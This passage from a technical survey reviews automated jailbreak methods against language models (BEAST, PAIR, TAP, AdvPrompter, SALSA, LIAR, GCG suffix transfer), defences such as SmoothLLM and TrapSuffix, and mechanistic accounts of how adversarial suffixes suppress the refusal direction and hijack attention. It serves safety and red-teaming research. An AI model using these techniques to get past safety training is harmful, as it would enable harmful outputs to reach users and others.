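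On Vicuna 7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests in 10 seconds each with $k = 3$, and on 98% in under three minutes with $k = 15$. An attack counted as successful if any of five answers contained no refusal phrase, but human raters shown 50 of the $k = 15$ attacks agreed with this test 96% of the time. On Llama 2 7B, BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two. Sampling likely tokens may be too narrow a search for a model this resistant, though the time limit also matters.

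### An attacker model that rewrites its prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, which replaces the search algorithm with a second language model, the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives its own prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new version. Because the feedback is text, the attacker can respond to the reason for a refusal, which a loss value alone doesn't reveal.

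PAIR usually needs fewer than twenty queries to the target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, reports that this is more than 250 times fewer than GCG needs. The count excludes calls to the attacker and the judge. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a rival method, notes that each query uses many tokens because PAIR's prompts are long and the attacker has to process the conversation history again.

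*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which lets the conversation branch. At each level, the attacker writes $b$ different revisions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards revisions that have strayed from the original request before they are sent to the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the $w$ best prompts survive to the next level. With $b = 3$ and $w = 5$, four levels require at most $3 + 9 + 15 + 15 = 42$ queries to the target. With $b = 1$ and no pruning, TAP would be a single PAIR conversation.

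It isn't clear how much PAIR gains from revising its prompts. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, ran PAIR against GPT-3.5 with 90 attempts per request. It succeeded on 98.8% of requests when the attempts were split into 30 conversations of three, and on 92.7% when all 90 were first attempts with no revision. They conclude that PAIR's success comes mainly from trying many prompts. Revision may still matter for the hardest requests, since it removed most of the remaining failures, but the test set had only about a hundred requests, so the difference is just five or six of them.

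### Reusing ordinary prompt optimisers

Developers use software that rewrites prompts to make a model more accurate at ordinary tasks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three such optimisers from the DSPy framework and changed only their objective. GPT-5.1 scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous), and the optimisers searched for the system prompt with the highest average score over 150 requests. The starting prompt was a one-line instruction to always answer. The table gives the average danger scores.

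| Optimiser | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised the score of every model, although Gemini's was already high at the start. SIMBA did best throughout. Shamsi and colleagues ranked GEPA second, but MIPROv2 scored higher than GEPA on Llama 4 and Qwen in their results. The optimisers ran with different search budgets, so the ranking is weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

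These scores are averages, not attack success rates, so 0.35 could mean that about a third of the answers were fully dangerous or that all of them were borderline. GPT-5.1 was both the target of the optimisation and the final judge, so a prompt could score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers checked 25 scored answers by hand and agreed with the scores, but that is a small sample for ruling this out. The attack also requires control of the system prompt, which a chat user doesn't have. Still, the experiment shows that someone can turn a standard development tool into a safety test by changing its scoring function.

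### Paying for the search once

GCG and AutoDAN run a new search for every request unless the attacker wants a universal prompt. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, in *AdvPrompter*, instead use amortised optimisation, which means using a lot of computation once to train a model that then predicts solutions quickly. AdvPrompter is a language model that reads a request and writes a suffix for it. Training alternates between searching for suffixes with a low loss on the target and fine-tuning AdvPrompter to produce them.

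AmpleGCG, a 2024 method by Liao and Sun, trains a generator on successful suffixes found by GCG, teaching it to map requests to suffixes. An attacker using the trained generator needs no gradients, but GCG used them to produce the training data.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) drops the request from the generator's input. It trains a variational autoencoder on 1,686 GCG suffixes made against three small open models. This network compresses each suffix into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it from them. Feeding random numbers into the rebuilding half then produces new suffixes that can be attached to any request.

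Rajput and Subramanyam give a bound to explain why this should work. Let $J(s)$ be the share of requests that suffix $s$ breaks, $p_A$ the distribution of the collected suffixes and $p_\phi$ that of the generated ones. Then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\phi}[J(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_A}[J(s)]\,\right| \le \lVert p_\phi - p_A \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The inequality is correct but explains little here, because $p_A$ puts all its probability on 1,686 exact strings. A generator that writes only new strings is therefore at distance 1 from $p_A$, and the bound then allows any success rate. The paper offers the inequality as an intuition, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

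On Llama 2 13B, SALSA succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 suffixes per request, and AmpleGCG-Plus, a later version of AmpleGCG, succeeded on 99%. With only one suffix per request, SALSA succeeded on 5%. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance, SALSA would succeed on 54% of requests with 15 tries, 72% with 25 and 92% with 50. The measured rates were 48%, 73% and 84%, so SALSA's success looks much like that of a weak attack repeated many times.

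The reported speed also measures only how fast suffixes are generated. SALSA generates 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, but the target model still has to answer 100 prompts. Beetham and colleagues measured 0.19 seconds for a short answer from Vicuna 7B. At that rate, 100 answers would take about 19 seconds, so generating suffixes 85 times faster would hardly shorten the whole attack.

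### Jailbreaking as alignment towards an unsafe reward

LIAR, an attack by Beetham and colleagues, needs no training or collected suffixes. It uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no safety training, to extend the harmful request by up to 30 tokens. It does this $N$ times, sends every version to the target and keeps the best result. This is best-of-$N$ sampling, which developers also use to pick a model's most helpful or safest answer.

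The shared method suggests a shared theory. Developers often align a model by maximising a reward while penalising it for moving too far from a reference model. LIAR's theory treats the writer of suffixes in the same way. Let $\rho_0$ be GPT-2's distribution over suffixes, $\rho$ the attacker's distribution, and $R(s) = -L(x \oplus s, \theta_0)$ the unsafe reward, which is high when the compliant opening is likely. The attacker wants

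$$\max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[R(s)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho_0), \qquad \text{solved by} \qquad \rho^*(s) = \frac{\rho_0(s)\,e^{R(s)/\beta}}{Z}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty keeps the suffixes fluent. Sampling from $\rho^*$ directly can be intractable, because the reward depends on the whole suffix while a language model writes one token at a time. Best-of-$N$ approximates this sampling with little computation.

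The theorem compares LIAR with $\rho_{\max}$, the attacker that maximises the reward with no penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\max}}[\log F(R)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{LIAR}}[\log F(R)] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\max}\,\Vert\,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

Here $F(R)$ is the share of GPT-2's suffixes that score below $R$. The proof replaces the reward with $\log F(R)$ on the grounds that this doesn't change which attacker is best. But it does change the size of the gap, so the theorem limits how far LIAR falls behind in rank, not in harmfulness. If ties are rare, the best of $N$ samples has an average $\log F$ of about $-1/N$ for any target model, even one that no suffix could break.

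The proof also relies on an earlier result about an approximate version of the best-of-$N$ objective. The bound is informative only if GPT-2 can produce the best suffix. In the experiments, GPT-2 was limited to its 50 most probable tokens at each step, so the divergence is infinite if the best suffix contains a token outside those 50.

The attack's results depend heavily on the target. The table gives the success rates that Beetham and colleagues report for 7-billion-parameter models, with times averaged over six targets.

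| Method | Setup | Time per suffix | Vicuna, 1 try | Vicuna, 100 tries | Llama 2, 1 try | Llama 2, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 99.1% | – | 23.7% | – |
| AutoDAN | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 92.7% | – | 20.9% | – |
| AdvPrompter | 22 hours | 0.13 s | 26.9% | 98.1% | 1.0% | 28.9% |
| LIAR | 37 s | 0.08 s | 12.6% | 97.1% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

Asking Vicuna 100 times with no suffix succeeded on only 6.7% of requests, so repetition alone doesn't explain the Vicuna result. On Llama 2, even 1,000 LIAR suffixes succeeded on only 9.3%. GPT-2's ordinary continuations seem to include many suffixes that work on Vicuna but few that work on Llama 2. AdvPrompter's training evidently made it more likely to produce suffixes that do work, which sampling from a model without that training can't do.

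The same paper proposes a measure of vulnerability called the Safety-Net, which is the difference in unsafe reward between a fully unsafe model and one that an attacker obtains by retraining the safe model towards that reward. This describes a fine-tuning attack, so using it to explain jailbreaks assumes that prompts can achieve something similar. The paper proves only an upper limit on the difference, so a high limit doesn't guarantee safety. It estimates that limit from how much the probability of the word "Sure" varies across ten suffixes. Llama 2 got the highest score and Falcon, which is easy to break, the lowest. But Pythia scored nearly as high as Llama 2, even though it complied with 76% of requests on LIAR's first try.

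### Fluent prompts and gibberish suffixes

Most gradient-free methods produce readable text because a language model writes it, but SALSA imitates GCG's gibberish. Readable prompts are more likely to get past a filter that rejects high-perplexity text. With this filter, GCG's success rate in Liu and colleagues' tests fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama 2, while AutoDAN's didn't change. BEAST's success rate fell less than GCG's, from 89% to 70% on Vicuna in Sadasivan and colleagues' test. BEAST samples tokens that are likely under the model, but then selects among them by their effect on the loss.

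Fluent prompts can change the original request, which is a drawback for researchers. A GCG suffix leaves the request intact and adds text with no obvious meaning, but an attacker model may soften the request until the target has no reason to refuse. TAP therefore checks for drift from the original request. Beetham and colleagues left PAIR and TAP out of their main comparison for this reason, but they acknowledge that a long LIAR suffix can also change the request, and that their keyword-based scoring wouldn't detect it.

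Fluent prompts may also exploit weaknesses that more models share. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts made for Llama 2 worked on 73% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 14% for GCG suffixes. They suggest that GCG overfits to the model that supplies its gradients. But the handwritten prompt that AutoDAN starts from already worked on 34% of requests to Vicuna, so some of this advantage came from the people who wrote it. Role-play prompts and gibberish suffixes may prevent refusal in different ways inside the model, because role-play gives the model a different situation to respond to and gibberish doesn't obviously do that.

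## Do optimised prompts still work on other requests and other models?

An attacker can reuse a working suffix on new requests or on new models. A suffix is universal if it keeps the loss $L(x \oplus s, \theta_0)$ low across many requests $x$, and transferable if the loss stays low when another model's weights $\theta'$ replace $\theta_0$. If the other model is a fine-tuned copy of the first, then $\theta' = \theta_0 + \Delta$, and testing transfer also tests whether the suffix still works after the weights change by $\Delta$.

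### One suffix, many requests

Suffixes optimised on several requests at once carry over well to new requests. The universal suffix that Zou and colleagues made for Llama 2 7B worked on 84% of new requests and 88% of its training requests. For Vicuna 7B, the rates were 98% and 100% respectively.

Suffixes optimised on a single request also work on others, but less evenly. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes, each made for one request to Gemma 2 2B. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests tested, a low threshold. The paper links the variation in their strength to how much of the model's attention they attract.

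Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 trials per model. Some requests were vulnerable to many of the suffixes. Some suffixes worked on many requests, and some failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

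Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in how well a suffix optimised for one request worked on another. A statistical model that also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes explained 61% to 79%. Success therefore depends much more on the particular suffix and request than on how closely the new request resembles the original.

### The 2023 transfer results

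Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and a third on those two models plus two from Guanaco, another open model family. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | No suffix | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
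| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, succeeded. For PaLM-2, an attempt counted as a success if the model complied in any of eight answers. Each of the three original suffixes alone worked on fewer than half of the requests to each of these models, but the three joined together worked on 79.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5.

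Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also saw signs of overfitting. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated this experiment on a wider range of targets. They used three sets of source models from the 2023 work, optimised three suffixes on each set, and tried them on 13 open chat models. Each search could run for 24 hours, and the average was about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. Because some models comply without any attack, Meade and colleagues reported the increase that the suffix caused,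 counting any decrease as zero:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

The transfer tests used the same 25 requests that the suffixes were optimised on, so any failure came from the change of model and not from unfamiliar requests. Some suffixes transferred to MPT 7B, Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B. On the six Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, the average increase was close to zero. Suffixes from BEAST and prompts from AutoDAN transferred just as inconsistently.

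These results are consistent with those of 2023. When Meade and colleagues followed the original procedure, including its scoring, they got similar rates on the Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT models and again saw no transfer to Llama 2 7B. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that transfer seemed more reliable in 2023 mainly because the earlier work covered fewer kinds of model.

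Suffixes optimised directly on the resistant models didn't transfer either. Those made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Many barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. Three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its success rate by an average of 4 percentage points, and two of them had no effect. Because results varied so much between runs, a high rate from one suffix, such as the 84% on Llama 2 7B, may not be typical of the method.

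### How the models were aligned

The six resistant models had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. The other models had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To study this difference, Meade and colleagues trained several models, including a Llama 2 base model fine-tuned on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. This fine-tuned model refused nearly as reliably as the preference-optimised models on ordinary safety tests, and its average was better than one of the Starling models'.

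After 100 steps of GCG, the suffixes had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling, but they had raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on most of the supervised models, including the one with copied refusals. Two models that refuse the same plain requests can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an optimised suffix.

It is less clear that preference optimisation causes the resistance. Meade and colleagues made one direct comparison, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, a preference method. GCG broke both versions about equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for DPO to work well. People had also extensively tested several of the larger preference-optimised models for safety, which could explain some of their resistance.

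Suffixes that broke a supervised model also worked on requests they were not optimised for, including hate speech and questions on controversial topics. On the four models in the main results, the suffixes did better on 25 unseen requests from the original dataset than on the 25 used in the search. The test requests were similar in length and often in style, so longer or differently worded ones might be harder. Even so, a suffix can evidently work on almost every request to one model and fail on another model.

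### What counts as a success

Zou and colleagues' automatic scoring rule counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so empty, incoherent or irrelevant answers pass. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, a model given a request about shoplifting with a suffix attached began with "Sure, here's a guide" and then gave advice on how to avoid stealing. The rule can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if it carries a legal warning, because the list includes the word "illegal".

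A judge model can catch many of these errors but makes others. Llama-Guard's agreement with human labels on 256 answers had a kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Llama-Guard also flags toxic answers that have nothing to do with the request. Meade and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, so their rates don't count answers that would have turned harmful after that point.

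*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) built a defence that exploits the weakness of refusal-phrase scoring. It fine-tuned models to give harmless answers without refusing when a prompt contains certain rare tokens, and to draw suffix searches towards those tokens. AutoDAN stops searching once the refusal phrases disappear, so it stopped too early on these models. All of its apparent successes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna 13B.

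The defence's headline figure also depends on an unusual scoring rule. Du and colleagues count an attack as defeated even if the model complies, as long as the suffix contains one of the rare tokens, because the defender could then trace it. Under this rule, the average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. (The paper's abstract gives the rate as below 0.01%, apparently because 0.01 was misread as a percentage.) But the models complied in 124 of roughly 1,500 attacks, or about 8%, so the defence still prevented most of the harmful answers, though fewer than the headline figure implies.

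### The tokens and how easily edits break them

Some tokens in GCG's random-looking suffixes have a recognisable function. Wang and Qi found that the suffixes from their method contained many words related to the format of an answer. Their loss gives extra weight to format words in the target, which may partly explain this, but Meade and colleagues' examples from ordinary GCG show something similar. One suffix optimised on Gemma 7B made the model answer one request in the voice of Yoda and another in alphabetical order, and the suffix contained words for both styles among the gibberish. The model was apparently following fragments of the suffix as instructions.

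Small edits often break these suffixes. SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, makes random character changes to a prompt and combines the model's answers to the altered versions. In Du and colleagues' tests, it reduced GCG's success rate from 71% to 2% on Vicuna 13B and from 28% to 10% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models could apparently still understand the edited requests, because the success rate of AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts, fell only from 49% to 46% on Vicuna and from 61% to 60% on Qwen. But readable prompts aren't always robust to edits, since AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 29% to 7%.

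### Newer commercial models

Du and colleagues also tested suffixes from a recent attack designed for transfer. Suffixes made on the undefended Llama 3 8B succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14% to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to GPT-4.1 Mini, as judged by GPT-4o. Suffixes made on Vicuna 13B succeeded on at most 3%. The paper doesn't report how often these target models answered the same requests without a suffix, so some of the successes may not be due to the suffixes. All three targets are small or older models, so the rates may not hold for today's strongest systems.

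The source model also affected transfer in Ball and colleagues' experiments. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B, which was hard to break, transferred better to the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes made on Qwen did to Llama.

### Suffixes after fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a released chat model for their own product and keep the new weights private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts made on a released model still work on its fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned eight open chat models separately on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, code and mathematics. The table compares GCG suffixes made on the released model with suffixes made on the fine-tuned model, with results averaged over each model's five versions.

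| Released model | Suffix made on released model | Suffix made on fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% |

The averages are 22% and 50%. In the middle column, a success means that the same prompt broke both the released model and the fine-tuned one, so these rates aren't survival rates. A survival rate would divide them by the suffixes' success rate on the released model:

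$$\text{survival} = \frac{\Pr(\text{breaks both models})}{\Pr(\text{breaks the released model})}$$

A little under half of the GCG suffixes that worked on the released models also worked on the fine-tuned versions, assuming GCG succeeded equally often on both. Suffixes optimised on the model a version was fine-tuned from also worked better than suffixes optimised on unrelated models, so fine-tuned versions seem to inherit specific weaknesses.

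Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning had weakened refusal in general, which it can do even with harmless data. Unlike Meade and colleagues, Tan and colleagues did not subtract the success rate without suffixes. However, a well-known handwritten jailbreak never worked on the fine-tuned Llama 2 models and had an average success rate of no more than 9% on the other families, which suggests that most of their refusal training was still effective.

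An attacker can also search for prompts that are likely to keep working after a model is fine-tuned. Tan and colleagues designed an attack to do this, and it succeeded on 63% to 89% of requests across the eight families. When they added preference training after the ordinary fine-tuning, it still succeeded on 54% to 76%.

Other weight changes stop the suffixes from working. Du and colleagues applied their defence with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. Suffixes made on the original models then had a success rate of zero on all three defended versions. This training specifically targeted suffix attacks, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary LoRA update would do. In Tan and colleagues' tests, prompts from their attack still worked on 66% to 85% of requests after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

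Tan and colleagues also tried a defence that rearranges a model's weights before fine-tuning. It reorders the units inside each MLP and rescales the attention heads in ways that cancel out, so the model's outputs don't change. The rearrangement alone therefore can't stop any suffix, however much it changes individual weights. But when models were fine-tuned from the rearranged weights, the success rate of Tan and colleagues' attack fell from 67–89% to 18–31% on the four families tested. If the rearrangement preserves the outputs exactly, the whole reduction must occur because fine-tuning proceeds differently when it starts from the rearranged weights.

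## Why does an optimised suffix stop a model refusing?

GCG finds a suffix by lowering the loss on a compliant opening, but this doesn't explain why about twenty tokens can overcome a model's training to refuse. Some researchers argue that this training leaves gaps that prompts can exploit. Others trace how a suffix changes the model's activations.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

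*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training, one of which is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusal conflict with the other two. In one of the paper's attacks, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The model writes the phrase because it looks harmless and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because an enthusiastic opening rarely leads to an apology in ordinary text.

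The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more kinds of text in pretraining than in safety training, so it has abilities that safety training never covered. GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits, and it answered harmful requests written that way. Wei and colleagues think its safety training probably contained no text this unnatural, but outsiders can't inspect the data to check.

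They tested the first idea by altering their attacks. When they replaced the cheerful phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers that the original phrase had produced. Another attack banned words that are common in refusals. When they inverted its rules, for example by inviting the model to apologise, the model gave no harmful answers to any prompt in the dataset. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts in their evaluation of models including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

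All of these attacks were handwritten, and the paper predates GCG, but both ideas seem to fit optimised suffixes. Like the cheerful phrase, GCG aims for a compliant opening, but it searches for a suffix that makes the opening likely instead of asking for it. A gibberish suffix is also unlike the prompts in ordinary safety training. However, a random string of tokens is just as unfamiliar, and in an experiment by Arditi and colleagues random suffixes left the model's internal refusal signal strong, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why particular strings work.

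*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also uses mismatched generalisation to predict that attack techniques a model resists one at a time should succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. The prediction is reasonable, but confirming it wouldn't show that mismatched generalisation is the cause. Combinations would also succeed if each technique weakened refusal slightly and the effects added up.

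### Why a misaligning prompt should exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that training can't make a model safe from prompts if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They treat the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

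$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small in an aligned model, but a prompt changes it. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the weight becomes $\alpha_s$, where

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_s} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Any text that is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely under $P_-$, the odds of $P_-$ against $P_+$ grow by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the two components then have roughly equal weight.

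The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight $\alpha$ must be above zero. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), the average behaviour score of $P_-$ must be at most some negative number $\gamma$. The components must also stay distinguishable, meaning that in text sampled from $P_-$, each further sentence must add more than a fixed amount $\beta$ of evidence for $P_-$ on average, however long the text already is. Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The proof constructs such a prompt, and Wolf and colleagues used the same construction to misalign real models from Meta's LLaMA family.

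They also prove that a system prompt asking for good behaviour gives only finite protection. For this result, they further assume a limit on how much the evidence for either component can vary from one text to another.

The first assumption is easy to meet, since a language model normally gives every token some probability. Distinguishability is harder to meet, because if a model tends to return to good behaviour after a passage of bad text, further bad text may stop adding evidence, and the proof then no longer applies. The prompt must also fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

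Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a misaligning prompt exists, which doesn't explain why GCG works. The prompts in the proof are passages of misbehaving text that may need to be long. The theorem doesn't imply that 20 tokens of gibberish will ever be enough, or predict which tokens would work. It does imply that a misaligning prompt still exists after training that only lowers $\alpha$, and a suffix search might find one. Wolf and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

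### The refusal direction

Researchers who study activations need something to measure. Arditi and colleagues compared the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For layer $l$ and template position $i$ after the request, they calculated the difference in means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

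This gives one candidate vector for every layer and position. They tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that best removed refusal when deleted from the stream and best caused refusal when added, with little other effect on the model. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the refusal direction $\hat r$, which abliteration removes from the weights.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied one suffix that stopped Qwen 1.8B, a small open chat model, from refusing. It ran 128 harmful requests through the model in three forms: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the residual stream had a large component along the refusal direction for the unchanged requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, that component fell to about the level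 seen for harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the components that normally produce the signal. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which copies information between positions in its own way. They measured how much each head writes along the refusal direction $\hat r$ and picked the eight that write the most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend mainly to the request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mainly to the suffix and wrote much less along $\hat r$.

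This explains how a suffix can suppress the signal without changing any weights. But the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model, a limitation that Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't test whether restoring the signal during the attack would bring refusal back.

### How a suffix takes over attention

A suffix can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by adding a signal that opposes refusal. An attention head's weights at any position add up to 1, so the more attention the suffix gets, the less is left for the request. Suppose the request carries 5 units of refusal signal and the suffix carries none. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the request and 10% to the suffix outputs $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ units. If the shares change to 20% and 80%, it outputs $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ unit. If the suffix also carries −1 unit, the output falls to $0.2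 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2$ units.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines this takeover across many GCG suffixes. The most important path runs from the suffix to the chat template's final tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model processes these tokens last before it starts its answer. The paper tests this path with attention knockout, which blocks attention only between two chosen groups of tokens. Blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix disables the attack, although the suffix is still in the prompt. This is stronger evidence than a change in attention patterns alone, because the experiment intervenes on the path itself.

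To measure how strongly a suffix hijacks attention, the paper uses a dominance score, which compares the suffix's contribution at the template tokens with that of the rest of the prompt. One way to express such a contribution is as a share. If $a$ is the vector that attention adds at a template token and $a_S$ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

$$\frac{a_S \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

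The shares of all parts of the prompt add up to 1, and a part whose contribution opposes the total has a negative share. By comparison, a raw attention weight can mislead, because a head may attend heavily to a token that contributes almost nothing.

Suffixes that work on more requests also tend to be more dominant. The rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, so rank on one measure accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank on the other. Interventions suggest the link is causal. Adding a reward for hijacking to GCG's objective made suffixes up to five times as universal, and weakening the hijacking inside the model at least halved the attack's success with little harm to ordinary performance.

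*AttnGCG* (2024) reported that GCG works better when its objective also directs the model's attention to the suffix. The resulting suffixes didn't transfer well to the newest models of the time, including GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5. Directing attention to the suffix in the model that supplies the gradients evidently doesn't guarantee the same effect in another model.

### Attention sinks

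Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. The first token of a text is the usual example. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found sinks in language models of every kind they examined, even small ones, and showed that sinks emerge during pretraining. A model therefore already has them when safety training begins.

In 2026, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reported that the tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%, though the typical effect was smaller. If 276% is a relative increase, the success rate must have started at 27% or less.

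The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. Sink tokens change the residual stream along this direction, and the changes build up from layer to layer until the stream is much less aligned with refusal. Attracting attention isn't enough by itself to weaken the refusal signal, because sinks such as the first token are also present in prompts that the model refuses. What the suffix's tokens add to the stream seems to matter as well.

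### Searching for a suffix that suppresses refusal

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, an attacker should be able to search for suppression directly. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, do this with activation-guided GCG. They keep GCG's search but replace the loss on a compliant opening with the size of the refusal signal. One version penalises the signal at a single layer $l^*$ and position $p^*$, and another averages the penalty over all $n_l$ layers and $n_p$ positions:

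$$L_{\text{one}} = \left(\hat r^\top h_{p^*}^{(l^*)}\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n_l n_p}\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\left(\hat r^\top h_{p}^{(l)}\right)^2$$

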